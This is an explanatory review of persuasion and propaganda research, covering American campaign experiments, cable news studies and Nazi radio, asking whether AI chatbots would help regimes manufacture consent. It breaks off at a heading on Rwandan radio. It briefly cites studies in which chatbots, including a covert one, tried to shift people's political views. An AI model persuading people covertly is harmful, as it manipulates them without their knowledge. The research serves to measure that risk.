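# What persuasion and propaganda research predicts about political manipulation with AI

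## How persuasion is measured and what it means to manufacture consent

Manufactured consent is support for a government, or acquiescence in its rule, that exists because the government shapes what people see and hear. Governments have sought it through newspapers, radio, television and social media, and many people now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make it much easier to get. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue with millions of people individually for as long as each is willing to continue. Three bodies of research bear on whether this meaningfully raises a regime's capacity to manufacture consent. Political scientists in democracies have run field experiments on campaign messages and mostly find that the messages change few votes. Scholars of authoritarian states find that propaganda sometimes works, though not always by convincing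 anyone. More recently, researchers have tested language models and found large effects when participants are paid to talk to them and much smaller effects in everyday use. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured and how.

### Where the phrase comes from

The American journalist Walter Lippmann popularised the phrase "manufacture of consent" after serving as an intelligence officer in the First World War. The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* describes how the British government and press worked together during that war to spread lies, including the story of German "corpse factories". In *Liberty and the News* (1920), Lippmann wondered whether government by consent could last when "the manufacture of consent is an unregulated private enterprise". He was mainly criticising newspaper owners and editors. Two years later, in *Public Opinion* (1922),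 he turned to officials, who choose which facts reach the public because they hold the documents and attend the meetings. "Every official is in some degree a censor", he wrote. He thought the art of creating consent was old but improving quickly, because its practitioners had begun to use psychological research instead of rules of thumb.

In 1988 the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky borrowed the phrase for their book *Manufacturing Consent*. They argued that privately owned American media end up serving government and business without orders from a censor, because of their owners' interests, their need for advertisers and their reliance on official sources.

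Lippmann's generation feared propaganda when hardly anyone had measured its effects. Social scientists who began measuring them in the 1940s found much smaller effects than they expected. For *The People's Choice*, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign, and Berelson and Lazarsfeld published a similar study of a later campaign in 1954. *Persuasion*, a 2009 review by the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow, summarises the results: after months of campaigning most respondents held their original views more firmly, very few switched parties, and the switchers had if anything seen less of the campaign than other people. By 1960 Joseph Klapper had concluded from the accumulated surveys that mass communication more often reinforces opinions than changes them. This view, known as "minimal effects" or "limited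 effects", dominated the field for decades. *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, by Lowery and De Fleur, reports the fair criticism that findings from one Ohio county in 1940 are a weak basis for universal statements. Erie County's voters could also hear both parties, which many governments try to prevent.

### Four things a government may want

The early studies measured whether a campaign moved people from one party to another. A government that controls the media may want this too, but a different effect is often enough.

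A government or campaign may want to change beliefs, so that citizens think the economy is growing or that the other side started the war. It may want to change votes or other actions, such as enlisting or staying away from a protest. Beliefs can change without actions changing, and the reverse. A reminder to vote can raise turnout without changing anyone's opinions, and a person can lose faith in a ruling party and still vote for it.

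A third aim is acquiescence, which means going along with a government without being convinced by it, for example from fear or because others seem to support it. Larreguy and Marshall (2019), in *The Incentives and Effects of Independent and Government-Controlled Media*, describe one way media can produce it. People who hear a broadcast know that others have heard it too, so it can coordinate people who prefer to act as others do. Larreguy and Marshall point out that a report could even improve people's private opinion of one candidate while coordinating them around another.

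The last aim is to keep people ignorant of alternatives. Someone who never hears about the strike in the next province or an opposition party's proposals doesn't need to be persuaded about either.

Scholars of authoritarian media make a related distinction between soft and hard propaganda. Soft propaganda consists of state messages made to be believed or enjoyed, such as slanted news, dramas and viral videos, and it mostly serves the first two aims. Hard propaganda is heavy-handed and may work by displaying the state's power. If it works at all, it probably serves the aim of acquiescence.

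Most persuasion research measures beliefs and votes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow define persuasion as the sending of messages and explicitly exclude payment and coercion. An experiment that shows a message to one person in private also cannot detect the effect of everyone knowing that everyone else has seen it. So a finding that a message changes few minds is good evidence about its effect on beliefs and votes, but rather poor evidence about its effect on acquiescence.

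### Survey, field and natural experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show a message to randomly chosen participants and then ask for their views. For instance, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), measured people's attitudes to a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, had them talk with an AI model or read a message from one, and repeated the questions immediately afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups who do and don't see a message alike on average, so a difference between them afterwards is the effect of the message. The weakness is that researchers arrange for participants to pay attention to the message, which people may not do outside the survey.

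A field experiment randomly assigns messages or tools to people in their ordinary lives. Before a 1998 congressional election in New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green sent canvassers to randomly chosen households to urge people to vote, then checked public turnout records.

Researchers cannot randomly assign who receives a dictatorship's television broadcasts, so they often study propaganda through natural experiments, which use an accident of history or geography in place of random assignment. Larreguy and Marshall explain the most common version. Researchers take a transmitter's location and power, calculate how hills and distance weaken its signal, and compare otherwise similar places that can and cannot receive the station. This avoids a problem with ordinary surveys, where a channel's viewers may have supported its favourite candidate before they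 started watching. However, the comparison measures the effect of access to a station, and many people with access never tune in, so it usually understates the effect on actual viewers. It also measures the combined effect of everything the station broadcasts, so it can be hard to tell which programme mattered.

Field experiments have a gap like the one between access and viewing, because some people assigned to a message never receive it. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a message, whether or not the person received it. The complier effect is the estimated effect on people who received the message because they were assigned to it. In New Haven, turnout was 47.2% among people assigned to a canvasser's visit and 44.8% among the rest, so the intent-to-treat effect was 2.4 percentage points. But canvassers reached only 27.9% of the people on their list. If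 assignment had no effect on the people they missed, the whole difference came from the people they reached, and the complier effect is 2.4 divided by 0.279, or about 8.6 points.

A government deciding whether to pay for a campaign should care about the intent-to-treat effect, because it includes the people who never opened the door. The complier effect is a better guide to what would happen if the government reached more people, although those who are hard to reach may also be harder to persuade.

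### Points, standard deviations and votes

Researchers report persuasion effects in units that are easy to confuse. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy by 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale. If everyone moved from 30 to 40, they would all still oppose the policy, and a referendum would have the same result as before. If a fifth of people moved from 25 to 75 and nobody else moved, the average change would also be 10 points, but 20% of the electorate would have switched sides. Many AI studies call points on such a scale "percentage points", which can lead readers to mistake them for shares of the vote.

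Other studies divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers are spread. Results from a five-point scale can then be compared with those from a hundred-point one, but they also depend on how divided people were to begin with. A 10-point shift is 0.33 SD when the standard deviation is 30, but 0.67 SD when opinion is more uniform and the standard deviation is 15.

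In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the political scientists Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report one effect in several units. A single conversation about universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) with an openly persuasive chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. That was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When they treated one of their questions as an imaginary ballot, the shift was 21 percentage points. That last figure depends on their counting neutral answers as votes against, which turned a small step from "neutral" to "agree" into a whole vote. Participants also answered moments after the conversation, with no opposing campaign and no actual election.

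### The persuasion rate

For behaviour such as voting, economists have a common yardstick in the persuasion rate: the share of people who change their behaviour among those who received a message and were not already doing what it asked. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, the published version of their review, use it to compare studies of voters, consumers and donors. In words, the formula is

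f = (change in behaviour / change in exposure) × 1 / (share not already persuaded)

A television station might reach 40 percentage points more of the population in some towns than in others. If the party it favours gains 2 points in the towns with more coverage, and half the voters there were not already persuaded, the persuasion rate is f = (2 / 40) × (1 / 0.5) = 10%. The station persuaded one in ten of the people it reached who were not already persuaded, though the election result moved by only 2 points.

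The formula follows from a simple model. Let y0 be the share of people who would support the party without the message, and e the share whom the message reaches. If the message persuades a fraction f of the unpersuaded people it reaches, total support is y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). The difference in support between towns with more exposure and towns with less is then the difference in e, times f, times (1 − y0). Solving for f gives the formula. The model assumes that exposure is random, so that the message doesn't mainly reach people who already agree, and that f is the same everywhere.

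In New Haven, about 55% of people would not have voted without canvassing, so the formula turns the complier effect of 8.6 points into a persuasion rate of 15.6%. The effect of the same canvassing drive is therefore 2.4, 8.6 or 15.6, depending on the measure.

Errors in estimating how many people received a message can greatly change the persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of mailings that raise turnout by 1 point in a place where 80% vote anyway and only 10% of the target group received a mailing. The persuasion rate is then 50%, but if only 5% had received one, it would be 100%. Rates for party vote shares need a further adjustment, so the simple formula often does not reproduce the published figures. For the arrival of the Fox News channel in American towns before the 2000 election, the simple formula gives about 25%, while DellaVigna and Gentzkow report 11.6%. They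 also warn that the rate varies with the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and the audience's prior beliefs. The rate is an average, so a government could not infer from it what a second station would add.

### Exposure and acceptance

The quantities e and f correspond to an older idea in psychology. In the 1960s William McGuire treated persuasion as a sequence in which a message must first reach a person (exposure) and then persuade them (acceptance). The chance that a message works is roughly the chance of exposure times the chance of acceptance once exposed.

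The political scientist John Zaller developed the idea into a theory of public opinion in 1992. As Larreguy and Marshall summarise it, people who ignore politics rarely receive a message, while well-informed people with strong views receive it but know enough to reject it. People in between are the easiest to persuade, because they pay some attention but lack the background to see what is wrong with an argument. Zaller added that people asked for an opinion draw on whatever considerations they have in mind, and that old considerations fade unless something renews them. If he is right, a survey taken minutes after a message measures its effect near its peak.

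The product of exposure and acceptance matters more than either one alone. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot that discusses politics with 3% of the population and persuades 20% of them moves 0.6% of the population. A dull state broadcaster that reaches 80% and persuades 2% of them moves 1.6%. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) mainly criticize research on AI persuasion because most of it had measured acceptance and taken exposure for granted.

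Laboratory experiments often changed the opinions of a third to a half of the audience, while Lazarsfeld and his colleagues estimated that a whole election campaign had moved about 5% of people. In 1959 Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist who had worked on the US Army's wartime experiments with persuasive films, used similar reasoning to argue that these results did not really conflict. Experimenters show the message to everyone, including people who disagree with it, whereas in ordinary life people mostly choose material that suits them. Experimenters also tend to measure opinion immediately and to pick issues on which views are loosely held. Surveys come later, after people have talked with friends and family, and often concern long-held loyalties.

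Later comparisons support him. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, randomly assigned registered voters in one city to a laboratory or a field experiment with newspaper material, and found significantly larger effects in the laboratory. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared survey experiments on immigration and Medicare (US health insurance for older people) with real government announcements on the same topics. The survey experiments changed attitudes, while the announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole but did affect the people who had come across them. At least in that case, the difference was mostly due to exposure.

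The size of this discount is far from settled. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. These experts were considering American campaigns, where an advertisement competes with everything else a person might watch or hear. A state that owns all the channels faces less competition, so the discount for its messages could be quite different.

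## American election campaigns and the near-zero effect of contact

A typical congressional campaign in the United States spends almost half its budget on television advertising, and campaigns also mail, phone and visit many voters. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) give a best estimate of zero for the average effect of this advertising and contact on whom people vote for in general elections, where candidates of different parties face each other.

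### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman first combined 40 existing field experiments (and a few natural experiments) in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of many studies' results. Contact in the two months before a general election raised support for the favoured candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from −0.29 to 0.55. So one contact persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Low exposure can't explain much of the small average, because wherever they could, they estimated the effect on people the campaigns actually reached. Unreliable survey answers don't explain it either, since experiments that relied on precinct vote counts gave an average of −0.02 points.

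Campaign contact had a larger effect where voters had no party label to go by. In ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a policy, contact moved votes by 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). In primaries, where a party's voters choose its candidate, the average effect was 4.5 points. Kalla and Broockman call the effect in primaries clear too, but its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero, so the evidence is weaker than for ballot measures.

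Few earlier studies had measured the effects of personal conversations precisely, so the pair ran nine of their own, seven of them randomised experiments, in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. The organisation first recruited voters into online surveys that covered many subjects, so that voters would not connect the surveys with the later visit. Canvassers then knocked on their doors and delivered either a political message or a placebo message. In the political version, they asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it. Researchers then compared the people who opened the door and heard the political message with those who opened it and heard the placebo.

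In the experiments that measured opinion within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point against the campaign's preferred candidate, with a standard error of about one point. Adding the earlier studies of personal contact brings the average to 0.58 points in the candidate's favor (−0.50 to 1.66). Poor canvassing doesn't seem to explain these small effects, since the canvassing group Working America raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in 2016.

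### Early effects and unusual candidates

Kalla and Broockman found two circumstances in which contact seemed to work in general elections. One was contact long before election day, if researchers measured its effect immediately. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that tracked such effects over time. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
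|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers in state legislative races | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television advertising for Rick Perry, running for governor of Texas | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing in a 2015 special election in Washington State | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not measured |

The effect of Perry's advertisements disappeared within a week. The standard errors in the later columns are too large for any single row to rule out a remaining effect of about 2 points, but the results from the four campaigns are fairly consistent. An experiment that tested seven kinds of early advertising found little effect, and including it lowers the average early effect to 2.1 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

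The other circumstance is an unusual candidate facing a campaign that has identified which voters might defect. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its position, many of whom didn't realise that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. The letters moved their votes by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6). In Ohio in 2016, Working America used early experiments to identify responsive groups and then concentrated on them, which had an estimated effect of 2.8 points in the presidential race (0.3 to 5.2). According to a brief on this work from the Scholars Strategy Network, which publishes academics' summaries of their research, such targeting in one state yielded 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition.

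Kalla and Broockman warn that these successes could be due to chance, and they doubt that most campaigns could repeat them, because most voters never answer the surveys that the Oregon method requires. A government with detailed records on its citizens might find this easier, although Working America identified its persuadable voters through experiments, not from records alone.

### How much advertisements differ

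An average effect near zero could hide some messages that work very well. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) looked for such messages in the 2016 presidential campaign. In 29 weeks between March and November, the researchers showed new campaign advertisements to some members of a representative sample and a car insurance advertisement to others, then asked both groups about the candidates. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people.

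The average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Attacks worked about as well as positive messages, and independents were no easier to move than partisans. Coppock and colleagues estimate that true effects on the vote vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so some advertisements could do better than average, but not enormously better.

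Campaigns now run such tests themselves. In 2018 and 2020 the technology company Swayable conducted 146 survey experiments on 617 advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning groups. The average advertisement moved people's stated likelihood of voting for a candidate by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The last figure is close to the 2016 result. The true effects varied between advertisements, with standard deviations of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points, roughly half the averages. So a good advertisement was perhaps 50% more persuasive than an ordinary one, which matters in a close race even though both effects are small.

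Nobody seems able to predict which advertisements will work. Researchers coded the Swayable advertisements for tone, messenger, emotional appeal and other features that theorists and consultants recommend, and almost none of these features predicted success consistently from one set of races to the next. Testing was the only reliable way to find the effective advertisements. In simulations that assume a price of $200 per vote, a Senate campaign should spend about 10 to 13% of its media budget on experiments. Campaigns can therefore gain by trying many messages and keeping the best, but the gain is limited because advertisements have small effects to begin with.

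The effects are probably even smaller outside surveys. For *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (2022), Coppock, Green and Porter randomised Facebook and Instagram advertisements across Florida postal codes in 2018. People viewed the advertisements in full over 100,000 times, but the researchers found very small effects on the Democratic vote share.

This evidence covers the effect of one more message or a short burst of them, but many tiny effects could add up. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised test of an entire programme of social media advertising against Donald Trump, which lasted eight months in 2020 and cost $8.9 million. They found no average effect on turnout, although the effect varied with how likely voters were to support Trump. The programme's designers also wanted to change how people voted,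 but turnout records can't show whether they succeeded.

### Years of Fox News and a month of CNN

Studies of the conservative Fox News Channel, which can reach the same people every day for years, find larger effects than most studies of campaign contact. Fox launched in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times, so economists could compare similar towns with and without it. In *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a summary of their 2007 study, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox's arrival raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote from 55.6% to between 56.0% and 56.3%, and that Fox persuaded 4 to 8% of its audience to vote Republican. The second estimate is lower than the 11.6% in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's later review.

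Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places in the earlier study's comparison group had Fox in 2000. With better data, Fox's effect on the Republican vote share falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. They also used a different natural experiment, based on channel numbers. People watch channels with low numbers more, and Fox's number in a town depended largely on when the local cable system had room for it. A favourable position led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week, which raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among the people it affected.

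Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose channels that suit their ideology and their ideology shifts with what they watch. In the model, removing Fox from cable would have cut the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grows because Fox's audience grew and its slant became more conservative. The comparison of towns with and without Fox supports the figure for 2000. By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox, so the largest estimate can't be checked this way and deserves less confidence.

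Kalla and Broockman, who wrote the review of campaign contact, later studied how such viewing affects individuals. They explain in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find heavy Fox viewers, then offered a random group $15 an hour to watch the rival channel CNN for four weeks in September 2020. They used quizzes about the programmes to check that people had watched. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the 763 participants were overwhelmingly strong conservatives who had watched about 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

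The participants learned things that Fox had hardly covered, such as how Trump had handled the pandemic. They became less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and they rated Trump 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", which records how warmly people feel about someone. They did not like CNN any better, so people can apparently learn from a source they distrust. The experimenters found no effect on vote choice, but a sample of 763 is too small to detect shifts of half a point like those in the early Fox studies. Two months later, according to Lempinen, most participants had returned to Fox and their earlier opinions.

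Milder exposure to partisan news has smaller effects. Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021) describes an experiment that increased people's exposure to partisan news sites around a midterm election. Researchers detected no change in political attitudes, but participants' trust in the media fell and was still detectably lower almost a year later.

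### Why one more message does so little

Party loyalty is the obvious explanation for the near-zero effect, and the difference between general elections and ballot measures supports it. So does a 2016 canvass in North Carolina that left the same voters leaflets about two races. Support rose by about 9 points in a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court and by less than 4 in the partisan race for governor. However, if loyalty were the explanation, advertisements should have moved favourability less in the general election than in the primaries. Coppock and colleagues found that they moved it slightly more, though the difference was within the margin of error.

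Loyal voters might reject unwelcome information, or they might have already heard most of it. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tried to separate these possibilities with four survey experiments on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Voters knew much less about Joe Biden than about Trump. If loyalty made people reject new information, messages about either man should have failed. Kalla told Grossmann (2022), in *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, that messages about Biden, positive or negative, moved the vote margin by about four points, compared with one and a half for messages about Trump. (A person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so four points on the margin is about two points of vote share.) Republicans who read favourable messages about Biden moved towards him, including those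 with a strong party identity. Specific messages were also more persuasive than vague ones.

Kalla doesn't expect effects of this size outside a survey, and two candidates in the same election can differ in many ways besides how well voters know them. Still, the results fit the idea that people adjust their views in proportion to how much they learn. Party loyalty still plays a part, because a party label tells voters most of what they want to know about a candidate.

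Voters might instead have received so many leaflets and calls that another makes no difference. This is unlikely for canvassing, because the vast majority of voters in Kalla and Broockman's competitive races had received no other persuasive visit. Coppock and colleagues also report no significant difference between battleground states, where people see far more advertising, and the rest of the country. Their estimated effect on votes is 1.7 points lower in battleground states, with a standard error of 1.0, and the average effect is only 0.7 points, so this comparison is weak evidence about votes. Saturation with information from all sources, including ordinary news, is harder to rule out, but that explanation is much the same as Broockman and Kalla's.

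Critics of the older research on minimal effects argued that rival campaigns cancel each other out. Experiments that randomly choose which individuals receive a leaflet answer part of this objection. An opponent who doesn't know who received the leaflet can't reply only to those people, so a targeted counterattack isn't masking a large effect. But both groups in the experiment are exposed to the opponent's campaign, so comparing them can't show what the leaflet would have done without that campaign.

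Persuasion in the summer rarely lasts until November because its effects fade. Fading can't be the full explanation, since contact late in the campaign mostly fails even when researchers measure its effects immediately. Most likely, early messages bring a few considerations to mind, these fade, and by autumn voters have heard the competing arguments and settled on a party.

### One more message or control of the channel

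These results measure the effect of adding one more message to an open contest, whereas a dictator can control the channel. This is the main objection to applying them to dictatorships, and it seems right about the near-zero effect. Kalla and Broockman attribute that effect to party labels and competing information, and a one-party state can suppress both. Fading effects would also matter less if a broadcaster could repeat its message daily. Martin and Yurukoglu simulated a single owner of all the cable news channels and found that it could influence elections substantially more than the separate channels could. The CNN experiment also supports the objection, since much of what Fox viewers learned was news that Fox had left out. They could not have learned it by switching channels if the state had filtered it out of every outlet.

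The objection is much weaker when applied to additional messages from a regime that already controls the channels. Americans barely responded to new messages about Trump, probably because they had already heard so much about him, and people who have watched the same ruler on television for twenty years would presumably respond similarly. More messages, or better written ones, may add little. A regime should have more room to persuade people about subjects they know little about, such as a new war or an unfamiliar opponent, and controlling the first account they hear could matter a lot. American campaigns almost never have such control, so estimates of its effect have to come from countries where one side has had it, as the Nazis did with German radio after 1933.

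## German radio before and after the Nazi takeover

The Nazis gained control of German radio on 30 January 1933, when President Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor. Until then, the governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy since 1919, had kept them almost entirely off the air. Afterwards the Nazis shut out every party except their coalition partner. The transmitters and the audience hardly changed in those weeks, so the switch is a rare chance to see how much it matters who controls a channel. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used it in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* to estimate the effect of radio on votes, party membership and the persecution of Jews.

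In the late 1920s German radio carried music, lectures and weather but almost no politics. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War, and the government responded by broadcasting political news and speeches in its own favour. From 1923 until Hitler's appointment as chancellor, Nazi politicians appeared on the radio only four times. In the five weeks before the election of March 1933 they appeared 28 times, and Hitler spoke 16 times.

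### How reception stands in for random assignment

Adena and colleagues calculated the strength of the radio signal in more than 900 districts at every election and compared it with the share of households that paid for a radio subscription. A stronger signal raised subscriptions only within a certain range, because below it people could not hear the station properly and above it reception was already good. They used this relationship to predict each district's subscription rate, which averaged about 19% of households in 1930 and 23% in 1933. Using the predicted rate instead of the actual one keeps people's own decisions to subscribe from affecting the comparison.

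Reception was not random, because the transmitters stood in or near big cities and much of Germany is too flat for hills to vary the signal much. Good reception therefore partly reflected how close a place was to a city. To account for this, Adena and colleagues compared districts within the same region and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large town, religion, occupation, unemployment and how people voted in 1924, when few had a radio. They also ran 120 tests on elections from 1920 to 1928, which political broadcasts could not have affected, and found no more statistically significant results than chance would produce. Reception had no detectable relation to the Nazi vote in 1928.

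### Votes for and against the Nazis

The table gives the estimated effect of 8.2 more predicted radio subscriptions per 100 households, which is one standard deviation of the actual subscription rate across districts in 1932. Effects are in percentage points, and the approximate 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Who controlled radio | Effect | Interval |
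|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the 1929 referendum | Weimar government | −2.0 | −3.5 to −0.4 |
| Change in Nazi vote, 1928 to September 1930 | Weimar government | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.6 |
| Nazi vote as radio spread, 1930 to 1932 | Weimar government | −1.9 | −3.3 to −0.4 |
| Change in Nazi vote, November 1932 to March 1933 | Nazis | +1.0 | −0.1 to 2.2 |

So radio lowered the Nazi vote while the party's opponents controlled it, and raised it once the Nazis took control. The evidence for the gain in 1933 is weaker than for the earlier losses, although the gain is significant at the 5% level when Adena and colleagues use raw signal strength instead of predicted subscriptions. A permanent difference between districts can't easily explain the reversal, because it would have to hurt the Nazis in 1930 and help them in 1933. The reversal also appears when the researchers hold each district's signal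 at its 1928 level.

Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of the actual 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. Every district had some radio, so the estimates for a country with none are only approximate. The estimated effects are also modest compared with the rise in the Nazi vote from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, a period when the party had almost no access to radio.

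The 1933 figure combines the effects of five weeks of Nazi propaganda and the end of radio criticism of the Nazis. The comparison is with November 1932, when the chancellor, Franz von Papen, was using the radio to campaign against Hitler. Since the 1933 effect is smaller than the 1930 one, the end of the criticism could in principle account for all of it, if the effect of that criticism wore off quickly. The result is therefore rather weak evidence that Nazi speeches were themselves persuasive, though a government that seizes a station gets both effects and may not care which is larger.

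The persuasion rates show the same pattern. If each subscription served four voters, the message "don't vote for extremists" persuaded 36.8% of its eligible audience in 1930, while "vote for the Nazis" persuaded 9.8% in 1933. Adena and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because people can follow the first message by not voting. The 1933 campaign was also shorter and mainly targeted poor workers, who were less likely to own a radio.

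We can be more confident in the direction of these effects than in their size, which depends heavily on the method. When Adena and colleagues used radio signal strength to predict changes in subscriptions between 1931 and 1932, they estimated that one more subscription per 100 households cut the Nazi vote by about 2.1 percentage points (standard error 0.9). That is roughly nine times the estimate in the table for the same period. It would mean that each new radio turned several voters against the Nazis, which is hard to believe even if neighbours listened together.

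### Party members and denunciations

In 1932 radio reception had no detectable relation to the number of people joining the Nazi party, but between February and May 1933 more people joined where reception was better. Adena and colleagues write that radio persuaded 58% of these new members. Their coefficient seems to imply instead that radio increased the number of new members by 58%, which would make the additional members about 37% of those who joined. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the range for the share is roughly 11 to 55%. People also had reasons to join besides conviction. The party had just taken over the state, and so many people applied that it stopped accepting members in May.

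Elections after 1933 do not measure support for the regime, so Adena and colleagues studied how ordinary Germans treated Jews instead. They counted the Jews deported from each city before 1942, because most Gestapo cases against Jews in those years began with a denunciation by a neighbour. They also counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* from 1935 to 1938. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21% more deportations (very roughly 5 to 39%) and 22% more letters. The average city sent fewer than two letters, so the increase in letters was less than half a letter per city. They found no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials organised.

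### Where the propaganda backfired

These averages combine towns where the estimated effects ran in opposite directions. Adena and colleagues measured historical antisemitism by whether a German town with a Jewish community had massacred its Jewish residents during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In towns without a medieval pogrom, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger went with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters to *Der Stürmer*. The estimate for deportations is only just distinguishable from zero, while the estimate for letters is more certain. In towns that had seen pogroms, the coefficients imply increases of about 14% in deportations and 17% in letters.

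Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false came to think worse of the regime. These listeners may then have become less willing to cooperate with it, or more willing to hide Jews.

Adena and colleagues also measured receptiveness by the local vote for a far-right party in 1924 and by inequality in landownership in 1895, which they treat as a sign of how anxious people would be in a depression. In the least receptive quarter of places by either measure, radio typically had no detectable effect on deportations or letters, whereas a backfire would have reduced them. So the finding that propaganda did little among unreceptive people is fairly secure, but the finding that it backfired depends mostly on the measure based on medieval pogroms.

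Historians and economists are still arguing about that measure. In *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) allege econometric and historical errors in two prominent studies that trace the rise of the Nazis to the distant past. One of those studies supplied the pogrom data. The *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* says that leaving out Bavaria, one of their main tests, weakens some results but strengthens others, including the one for letters to *Der Stürmer*. The estimates of radio's effect on the vote don't depend on the medieval data.

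### Children who grew up under the Nazis

Five weeks of broadcasts to adults is far less exposure to propaganda than a childhood in Nazi schools and the Hitler Youth. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) measured the effect of such a childhood using surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans about their attitudes to Jews. They classified people as "committed anti-Semites" if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

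About 10% of people born in the 1930s were in this group, compared with about 4% of all respondents. After adjustment for education and other characteristics, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be in it than everyone else (roughly 3.5 to 8.0). The difference was 3.9 points (1.4 to 6.3) when they were compared only with others born before 1950. They were 6 to 15 years old when the war ended, so the effect had lasted more than half a century, whereas American campaign advertisements often lose their effect within weeks.

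The increase was larger in places where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914. But even where those parties had won no votes, the 1930s generation was about 4 percentage points more likely to hold extreme views. Schooling apparently did not backfire among children as radio may have among adults, probably because young children have few beliefs for a lesson to contradict.

Voigtländer and Voth think that schools and youth groups caused most of the rise in antisemitism, because local numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members did not predict how much it rose. This evidence is suggestive at best. The surveys recorded where people lived decades later, which may not be where they grew up, and almost all German children attended the schools, so there is no unschooled group for comparison. This generation also lived through the war and the defeat at a particular age, which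 may have affected their views. Men born in the 1920s, who spent longer under Nazi instruction, show no increase in extreme views. Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to the deaths of the most fanatical young men, many of whom volunteered for the Waffen-SS. Women of the same age do show the increase, which supports this explanation.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

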